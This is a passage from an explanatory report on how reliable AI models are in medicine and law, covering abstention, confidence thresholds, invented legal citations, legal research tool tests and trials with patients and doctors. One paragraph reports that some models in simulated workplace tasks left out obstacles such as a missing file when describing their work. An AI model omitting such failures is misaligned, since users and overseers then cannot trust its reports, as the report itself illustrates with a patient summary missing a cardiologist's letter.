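The check removed most errors for three of the four models, but it required running each model three times instead of once. The errors that remained were mostly ones the model made twice. About a third of GPT-5's errors remained, and about two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's. After the check, all four models still got less than 90 per cent of their remaining answers right.

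Repeated errors matter a great deal in medicine. A model that learned an outdated dose from thousands of pages can give the same dose every time, whereas a model guessing a birthday will probably change its answer. In Guan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 chose some outdated recommendations, and asking it again might have changed few of them. A second model trained on similar text could easily choose the same ones.

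A probe is a small program that estimates whether a model's answer is right from the model's internal activity, rather than from what it writes. It is trained on answers that people have already marked. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues as evidence that this activity carries information about accuracy. Few hospitals could build a probe, because most companies that sell models don't give customers access to the models' internal activity. A probe trained on answers about birthdays may also work badly on answers about drug doses. And if a model has learned an outdated dose as firmly as a correct one, its internal activity may look the same in both cases. Catching that error requires checking the answer against a source outside the model, such as the current guideline.

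### How often current models abstain

Questions about things that don't exist make an unambiguous test, because any answer other than "unknown" is wrong. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test of 57 models on 200 invented microbe names, with instructions that allowed "NA" for an unknown species. The models made up a classification 33.6 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for GPT-5 nano to 92 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B.

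GPT-5 nano did slightly better than the much larger GPT-5. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a small model can find it easier to recognize its limits. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some must estimate whether it has learned enough to answer. But Llama 3.2 3B is also small, so size by itself explains little.

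Models seem much better at noticing that a document lacks an answer. In Şenol and colleagues' matched test, models abstained or hedged on 96.6 per cent of questions when the answer was missing from the document, and answered 99.2 per cent correctly when the researchers put it back. The test was easy, though, because the word "REDACTED" marked the gap, while a real discharge letter that omits the patient's kidney function has no such label.

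A model's performance on one of these tasks was a poor guide to its performance on the other. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth of 14 models on invented subjects and first on incomplete documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented subjects and eleventh on incomplete documents. A hospital that uses retrieval should test models on both.

A model can also be highly accurate and rarely abstain. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the website Live in the Future reports hallucination rates of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 got 57 per cent of the questions right, so its 86 per cent is presumably a share of the other 43 per cent. That would mean it answered about 37 per cent of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6 per cent.

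Buyers of newer models have to check how the developer ran its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. Such cases can show whether a new version repeats old mistakes, but they don't give the error rate for ordinary questions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said OpenAI does not always properly explain its tests in the card. According to the launch post, the scores were the highest at any effort setting, so a hospital using a cheaper setting may get worse results.

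A model that carries out a task should report anything it could not do, and a confidence target for individual questions would not catch a failure to report it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Such an omission would be serious in a clinic. If a model summarises a patient's record without mentioning that it could not open the cardiologist's letter, the GP has no reason to look for the letter.

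### Choosing the target

An assessor can estimate t from two costs, counting a right answer as costing nothing. Let W be the cost of a wrong answer and N the cost of no answer. If the model answers with a chance p of being right, the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If it abstains, the cost is N. Answering is better when p is greater than 1 − N/W, so

t = 1 − N/W

Suppose wrong advice about ibuprofen would do the man with the sore back 100 units of harm. With a pharmacist ten minutes away, getting no answer would do him only 5, so the threshold t is 0.95. At three in the morning, when he would guess if the model didn't answer, getting no answer might do him 40 units of harm, and t falls to 0.6. If no answer would be as bad as a wrong one, the model should always answer. A wrong filing deadline could cost the worker with the overtime claim $5,000, while "I don't know, ask the legal aid clinic"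 might cost her an afternoon worth $50, so her t is 0.99.

These numbers are rough, but they show why one target for a whole product makes little sense. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. It doesn't specify how much better each is than the next, and no general document could. One wrong answer to a question can also be more harmful than another. For example, overstating a lift's capacity or a drug's maximum dose is worse than understating it.

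The assessor then has to find the confidence figure that corresponds to t. If answers with a stated confidence of about 97 per cent are right 90 per cent of the time, the cutoff for t = 0.9 is 97 per cent. A hospital can find this cutoff by running the model on its own questions with known answers. If about 30 answers near the cutoff contained no errors, a reliability below 90 per cent would be unlikely. For 99 per cent, the hospital would need about 300 answers with no errors. It would have to repeat the test when the developer changes the model.

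A high target also makes the model withhold right answers. In the invented example, abstaining on the 40 uncertain questions prevents 20 errors but withholds 20 right answers. Grok 4 lost more than a quarter of its right answers in the two-answer check. Doing nothing was often dangerous in the consultations that Wu and colleagues studied, so a model that always told the GP to ask a specialist would be unsafe if the specialist took weeks to reply. Patients who are repeatedly told to see a doctor may also switch to a chatbot that always answers.

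The model can give only the part of an answer that meets the target, or ask for the information it is missing. It could tell the man firmly that ibuprofen can interact with lisinopril, suggest that he ask about paracetamol, and leave it to the pharmacist to say whether he can take a single tablet. Or it could first ask whether he has kidney disease or takes a diuretic. He can answer in ten seconds, and his answer may be enough to bring the model's advice above the target.

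## Checking an answer against its sources

A hospital or law firm that can't rely on a model's confidence can check the model's answer against its sources. Law is a good field for testing how well this works, because lawyers have to cite authorities for their arguments, courts publish their decisions, and opposing lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes.

Suppose a legal aid lawyer takes on the worker's overtime claim. The employer argues that the worker sued too late. The lawyer has a model draft a reply, which argues that the employer broke the law wilfully and that the three-year limit therefore applies. The draft can fail in four ways:

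- It cites a case that doesn't exist.
- It quotes words that don't appear in the case it cites.
- It cites a real case for something the court didn't decide.
- It leaves out a controlling authority, meaning a statute or decision that the court has to follow.

A draft that relies on an overruled case has left something out too, namely the later decision that overruled it.

### Invented cases in court

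Invented citations became widely known in 2023 through *Mata v. Avianca*. Two lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT made up, and P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, penalized them. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Appeals courts now repeat that line to other lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

Judge Castel attached one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as a warning. Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, then copied its full text and added links to other invented cases. They removed the text within a few days (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026). Until then, a lawyer checking whether the case was real could have found it in either database.

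Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since identified 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. Not every entry led to a fine, and the database can't include inventions that nobody noticed. In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers.

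The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and he mainly credits better models. His database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of its cases came from the fourth quarter. He must still be adding older decisions, so the figures for recent quarters will probably rise, and the real fall may be smaller. Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the count, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers have drafted with AI.

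Some people may cite an invented case without meaning to use a model. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England cited one to the High Court, apparently from an AI response that appeared during an internet search.

Scientists also cite invented references, but they have no opponent who is paid to check their citations. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them.

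### Penalties and failed corrections

Penalties vary widely. Among the American cases involving lawyers for which Vaquill found a dollar figure, the median penalty was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. Law360 reports in *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* that a federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction, and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations.

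Courts have also begun to change their rules. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the legal authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". This goes further than a rule against invented cases, since a lawyer can cite a real case inaccurately. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule for AI but decided against it.

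A certificate is useful only if the checking behind it was done properly. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, the defendants told the court that a brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer who had filed it submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. He had delegated the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not verify the authorities himself. The judge ordered him to pay $2,500, according to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*.

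*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes another lawyer, who learned from a law clerk that his first draft contained invented quotations. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the original decisions, and fined him $1,000. Both lawyers edited their briefs, but they needed to open the decisions cited in them.

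Testimony needs checking as well as case citations. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal in a murder case included police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Searching a database of court decisions would not have revealed this, because testimony is in the trial record.

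### Tests of legal research tools

Legal database companies offered retrieval from real decisions as the solution. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in the spring of 2024 on three products: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the test so that they couldn't choose questions to suit the result. Eighty were general legal questions, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or time, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

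The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They graded an answer as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave no source for its main claims. Another grader, who had seen only the written criteria, agreed with the original grade on 85 per cent of a sample of 48 answers.

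Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one in six questions, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated on a third. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, also gave incomplete answers to 62 per cent of the questions. Nearly half of its complete answers were therefore hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

Checking only that the cited case exists would have missed many of the errors. Westlaw's tool described the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* as establishing the opposite of what the court held. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on searching cars as current law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overturned it. Its "hallucination-free" citations linked to real documents. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors about real cases potentially more dangerous than invented cases because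 they are harder to spot.

Better search would prevent only some of the hallucinations in legal research tools. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, but to only 20 per cent of those from Westlaw's tool. Westlaw's tool made a reasoning error in 61 per cent of its hallucinations, often after finding relevant documents. In one case, it attributed a defendant's announcement to the court.

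These results come from early products tested on deliberately hard questions, so they are a poor guide to how often a tool goes wrong in ordinary use in December 2026. But they do refute the claim that retrieval had solved the problem. The risk remained in April 2026, when a federal appeals court dealt with errors by a lawyer who admitted using CoCounsel, another Thomson Reuters product.

In October 2025, the company Vals AI published a newer independent test that compared three smaller legal products and ChatGPT with lawyers doing their own research. The tools answered between 79 and 81 per cent of 210 questions correctly, and the lawyers answered 71 per cent correctly, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The legal products cited better sources than ChatGPT, averaging 76 per cent against 70. Lawyers did better than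 the tools on about a third of the question types, such as distinguishing similar precedents or reconciling conflicting ones.

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, so the test can't show whether the products that Magesh and colleagues examined have improved. It also used an old version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-4. The lawyers scored 71 per cent, so a firm that refuses to use these tools will still make mistakes. But a tool that gets one question in five wrong needs checking even if a lawyer would have done worse.

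### Why a brief needs every citation checked

Small error rates add up over a long document. Suppose the model's draft for the overtime case has 20 citations, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of being bad. The chance of at least one bad citation is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, that chance is still 18 per cent. To get it below 5 per cent, the error rate would have to be about one in 400.

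Checking only a sample of an answer's citations doesn't help much. If one of 20 is bad, a lawyer who checks five at random has only a 25 per cent chance of finding it.

Real errors probably cluster rather than occur independently. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. If errors cluster like this, then for the same average error rate, more briefs will have no errors, and one bad citation is stronger evidence that others are bad too. But one good citation is only weak evidence that the next is good, so the lawyer who signs the brief still has to check them all.

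### What a full check costs

Free tools can do part of the checking. Hicks describes Citation Lookup, a tool from the non-profit Free Law Project that finds the decision a citation refers to. A version for developers compares every citation in a brief with a collection of more than 18 million. Neither version checks whether the decision supports the claim. The table gives invented times for a careful lawyer checking the 20 citations by hand.

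| Step | What it catches | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Look up each case | Invented cases | 20 |
| Search each decision for the words quoted | False quotations | 20 |
| Run each case through a citator, a service that tracks later decisions | Overruled cases | 20 |
| Read the passage cited and enough around it to see what the court decided | Real cases that don't support the claim | 200 |
| Search for relevant law without using the draft's citations | Missing authorities | 100 |

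The whole check takes six hours. If the lawyer needs one hour to produce and edit the draft with the model, and would need ten to research and write the brief herself, she saves three hours. This assumes that she reads each case in ten minutes. If the decisions are long and each takes twenty, the check takes nine hours and twenty minutes, and the brief takes twenty minutes longer with the model than without it. She would also need time to fix any errors she found.

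She could stop after the first hour of checking and appear to save eight hours. She would catch invented cases, false quotations and overruled decisions, but miss cases the model had misdescribed.

In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) thinks lawyers will often be in the position of the lawyer with the long decisions. He proposes that any efficiency gained from AI brings a matching increase in the need to check its output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that Yuvaraj has no robust new evidence for this and that firms adopt AI to speed up particular parts of a file, not all of it. The reply seems right about the range of tasks, but Yuvaraj's warning is still useful to a firm that doesn't budget for checking.

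Asking a model and checking its answer saves the most time when the answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. The lawyer might spend an afternoon looking for a case about an employer that altered its time sheets. If the model suggests one, she can read it in twenty minutes, and if the suggestion is bad, she has lost only that time. Checking a summary of a 300-page contract saves her little, because she has to read the contract to be sure that the summary mentions every unusual clause.

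A longer answer takes more time to check because it has more claims that can be wrong. In Magesh and colleagues' tests, Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those from Lexis+ AI averaged 219. A firm can make checking faster by asking for fewer citations and for the exact passage behind each one.

The person who checks also needs to understand what she reads. Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, advises users to verify every sentence but notes that less competent users detect fewer hallucinations. If the worker had no lawyer, she could look up the cases and search for the quotations, but she would find it much harder to tell whether a passage was the court's ruling or a summary of the employer's argument.

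### What the draft leaves out

When an answer omits a legal authority, as when the advice to the GP omits a test, there is no statement or citation about it to check. The reply in the overtime case might cite twenty trial-court decisions accurately, yet its argument could still fail because it never mentions *McLaughlin v. Richland Shoe*, the 1988 Supreme Court decision that defines a wilful violation of the overtime law.

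Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs run by Harvey, a company that sells legal AI. In these tests, even the strongest models sometimes dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or conceded points that the client didn't need to give up. A citation check can't catch either mistake, so a lawyer who knows the case needs to review the brief.

The design of a tool can make omissions harder to notice. Magesh and colleagues often saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool left out citations the database had flagged but kept the sentences that relied on them, which would leave lawyers without a link to the source when they most needed one.

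Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that citations alone do not show users enough of the basis for an answer. Users also need to see what the system retrieved, why it chose those sources, and which assumptions or omissions shaped the result. A list of every document retrieved would help the lawyer if the model had found *McLaughlin* and ignored it, but the list would not include the decision if the search had missed it.

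She therefore has to do her own search, preferably before she reads the draft, so that the draft doesn't determine what she looks for. She can also look at later decisions that cite the cases in the draft, or ask the model to write the employer's best response and check any new authorities it cites. These steps make a serious omission less likely, but she still can't know when she has found everything.

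If an answer leaves out a decision that helps the employer, the employer's lawyer will probably point it out in court. The GP has no opponent to do this, so she may not learn that a clinical tool left something out until the patient gets worse, even if the tool cites a guideline for every recommendation.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can check some AI answers completely. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, followed the next day, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

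A proof in Lean spells out every step in a formal language. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, definitions and results already proved. If a necessary step is missing, the kernel rejects the proof, even if a human reader could have overlooked the gap.

A mathematician who accepts the result has to trust Lean's kernel and the axioms. She also has to read the theorem and its definitions to make sure they express the original problem, since Lean would accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. She doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, even if it failed a thousand times first, because her grounds for believing the theorem come from the check. A patient who can't check an answer has to depend on its source's reliability.

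Some professional claims have parts that a program can check in a similar way.

| Claim | What a program can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The court wrote these words | Whether they appear in the decision | Whether the court was giving its own view |
| The employer owes $300 a week | Ten hours of overtime at one and a half times $20 | Whether the overtime law covers her job |
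| She sued in time | The number of days since each missed payment | Whether the employer acted wilfully |
| A child needs 200 mg of a drug | The child's weight multiplied by the dose per kilogram | Whether the child should take the drug |
| Ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril | Whether a drug database lists the interaction | Whether this man can safely take one tablet |

The program can do its part because someone has already put the question in exact terms, and most of a lawyer's or doctor's skill goes into doing that. For example, a program can calculate overtime pay from the hours and the rate, but the parties may disagree about whether time spent putting on protective clothing counts toward those hours.

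Legal questions may also have more than one defensible answer. Mik quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who contrasts legal decisions with line calls in tennis, which cameras now make at some tournaments. A ball either touches the line or doesn't, but legal decisions often involve grey areas that require judgement. Medical questions usually have a true answer, but nobody can derive it from axioms. A database entry on ibuprofen is only as reliable as the studies behind it, and a program that finds the entry has not checked those studies.

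Software can still run the checks in the middle column before an answer reaches the professional. If a hospital sets this up, the GP can spend her fifteen minutes of checking on the last column, where she is harder to replace.

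## Testing the model with the people who will use it

A correct answer helps only if the user gives the model the right facts, notices the answer and acts on it. Benchmarks and citation checks can't show how often this happens because they leave the user out. In trials with patients and doctors, people often failed to benefit from advice that the model got right.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve.

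Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the medical conditions that led to that choice. Three groups could each chat with a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group gave 600 responses.

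The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent.

The control group did about as well as the people using models at choosing a level of care, and better at identifying conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. If a third of the people using models named one, about 47 per cent of the control group would have done so. The control group had the NHS website, so the trial doesn't show that a model is worse than no help at all. The comparison is still realistic, because most people in Britain have the website too.

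### Where the right answers were lost

The researchers searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the answers went missing.

| Share naming a relevant condition, per cent | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

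Part of the loss occurred because participants left out important facts. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

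In another scenario, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which may explain the difference. But the other symptoms were worrying enough that the model should have asked the first how the headache began.

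An even larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, since at most about half of these mentions can have reached the participants' final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0 per cent of them were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

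The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model gave a participant part of an American phone number and recommended calling the Australian emergency number. A few participants noticed that a model had misunderstood them and steered it back to the right answer.

### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Bean and colleagues also gave the same models 236 MedQA exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80 per cent on the matching questions, while fewer than 20 per cent of the participants using it gave the right answer.

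Exam questions include the important facts, but participants had to decide which facts to tell the model and which of its suggestions to believe.

The other test replaced participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, which was instructed to use everyday language and no medical knowledge when it asked one of the three models for help. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people. They were also much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none. How often they named a relevant condition in a scenario was unrelated to how often real participants did.

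A hospital can still use simulated patients to find obvious faults, such as a wrong emergency number, but not to estimate how many real patients will choose the right care.

The trial has limits. Participants acted out a written scenario for £2.25, and someone with a real headache might be more careful or more frightened. The researchers used models from 2024 and collected the responses between August and October of that year. Newer models may ask better questions, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with them.

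Recent models do better when researchers test them alone. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.7 per cent of 150 responses about breathing problems, and in 8 per cent of the 50 high-risk ones. Grok 4.1 did so in 13.3 per cent of all responses and 22 per cent of the high-risk ones. In the Oxford trial, though, good results from models alone did not carry over to their users.

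### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how a product meant for patients handles triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. The researchers wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made care hard to get. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department immediately.

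In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52 per cent, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This figure attracted a lot of attention but rests on only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. The 52 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, but it does show a serious weakness in these two cases.

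Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that a message offering crisis support appeared unpredictably. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal test results. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but that does little for a patient who asks it whether to go to hospital.

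*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, a reply by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), argues that the form of the test strongly affects the result. The researchers tested six other models on the original cases, without the 16 variations. The table shows how often the models recommended care that was not urgent enough in the emergencies.

| How the researchers asked | Not urgent enough, per cent |
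|---|---|
| Original wording, answer is one of four letters | 17 |
| A patient's wording, answer in the model's own words | 50 |
| A patient's wording, answer is one letter | 21 |

The models' written advice was often better than the 50 per cent suggests. For the patient who might have ketoacidosis and had no test results, they typically recommended checking glucose and ketones, being seen that day, and going to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The graders had to reduce this advice to one of the four levels, and usually chose "within 24 to 48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a small sample of the answers thought most were safe.

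Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their reply doesn't clear it. They have also dropped an earlier claim that natural wording generally improves triage. But they make a good case that a single answer from a model is an incomplete test. About 60 per cent of the written answers depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37 per cent included a question for the patient. In real use, the patient would respond and the advice might change.

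Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse results with real patients than with their tidy test cases, because patients leave out symptoms and misapply advice, and the Oxford trial supports them. "Go to hospital if your ketones are high" is good advice for someone who tests their ketones, but a frightened patient may remember only the advice to be seen that day. Neither triage study can show how often that would happen.

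### Doctors who leave out good advice

Doctors know what to tell a model and can judge more of what it recommends. Wu and colleagues tested how much this helps in a randomized study of 101 American generalist physicians, using the cases from their NOHARM benchmark. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

- ordinary resources such as internet search and reference works, without AI
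- a chat window with GPT-5.4, the strongest model on the benchmark's short prompt when the study ran in April 2026
- any resource they liked, including AI

This gave 606 plans, 202 for each condition. Every physician worked under all three conditions, in varying order, so differences in skill between physicians largely cancel out. The researchers scored the plans against the specialists' ratings and gave severe errors the most weight.

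Physicians scored higher when they could use AI. Some chose not to use it, and those who did outscored those who didn't by an even larger margin. That larger margin is weaker evidence that AI helped, because the physicians who chose to use it may have differed in skill or had different cases.

The gain was modest, and physicians with AI still scored below the leading models working alone. The transcripts suggest this was because physicians who used the chat window sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left the model's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. They also included good recommendations that the model had missed. The researchers calculated that if physicians had added everything the model recommended to their own plans, they would have scored higher than both the model and their own actual results.

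Strict grading may explain some of the gap, because a physician may leave out advice that seems obvious, such as telling the patient to come back if she gets worse. The instructions did ask for complete plans, but a model can write out routine advice without getting tired. AI may also have improved the plans partly by reminding physicians to write down things they already did. Still, a GP who leaves an important test out of the plan may also forget to order it.

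These physicians under-relied on the model, rejecting or overlooking correct advice. The opposite problem is over-reliance, or accepting wrong advice, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. A warning to treat every answer with suspicion might prevent a wrong prescription, but it might also lead the GP to ignore the model's suggestion of the test she had forgotten. The study is good evidence of under-reliance, but its published results don't show how often physicians copied the model's mistakes, so over-reliance may have been common too.

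### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried to make good advice from its AI tool, AI Consult, harder to overlook. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year supervised internship. The first version of the tool gave feedback only when a clinical officer clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinical officers used it in about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored correct advice.

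In the version Penda introduced in January 2025, GPT-4o reads the clinical officer's notes in the background whenever she finishes an important part. A green mark means the model found nothing of concern, and a yellow bell means there is advice she can choose to read. A red alert appears when the model identifies a serious problem, and she has to acknowledge the alert before continuing.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinical officer had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions also gave too many red alerts for missing details of the patient's history, so Penda raised the threshold for these alerts.

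Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians reviewed records from the visits and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The tool avoided about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. When GPT-4.1 graded the same kind of records, the fall in treatment errors was larger, at 22 per cent, which is a reason to keep human graders. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

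Better records do not always mean healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 per cent).

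The raw figures slightly favour the control group, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI. One reason for adjusting is that the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The largest clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. The margin of error runs from 45 per cent lower odds to 8 per cent higher, so the trial is compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or a small harm.

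A clearer answer would need a much larger trial, because treatment failed in only about 2 per cent of patients in each group. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent would take nearly 150,000 patients by the usual formula, even without allowing for differences between clinical officers. Epocrates reports that detecting a modest benefit in such clinics would take more than 100,000.

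The trial confirmed that records improved. Reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group, but antibiotic prescribing and the treatment of high blood pressure did not clearly improve. Individual patients can still benefit a great deal. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that, without the tool, she would have sent home a child whose illness a specialist later confirmed.

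Clinical officers relied too little on the model's advice even when they received red alerts. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinical officers fully followed only 195 of the 1,000 and partly followed 573. They therefore disregarded at least part of the advice in at least 723 of the 918 good alerts. Some partial compliance was reasonable, but the panel judged the clinical officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases.

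The Oxford trial also used GPT-4o, with much less success. In Nairobi, a trained person wrote the notes and the model read them automatically, so the result depended less on the user knowing what to ask. The trials measured different things, so they don't prove that this caused the difference, but they suggest that a hospital should test the whole product, including when and how its advice appears.

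### Can lay people tell good advice from bad?

There is little evidence on whether patients who can't judge the medicine in an answer can still notice that it is careless or incomplete, and most of that evidence is discouraging. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and complete, while the lay people rated all three about equally well.

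The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. With Gemini, however, lay people placed more trust in the answers that physicians thought accurate. Both patterns are weak evidence because there were only ten lay raters, aged about 25 on average.

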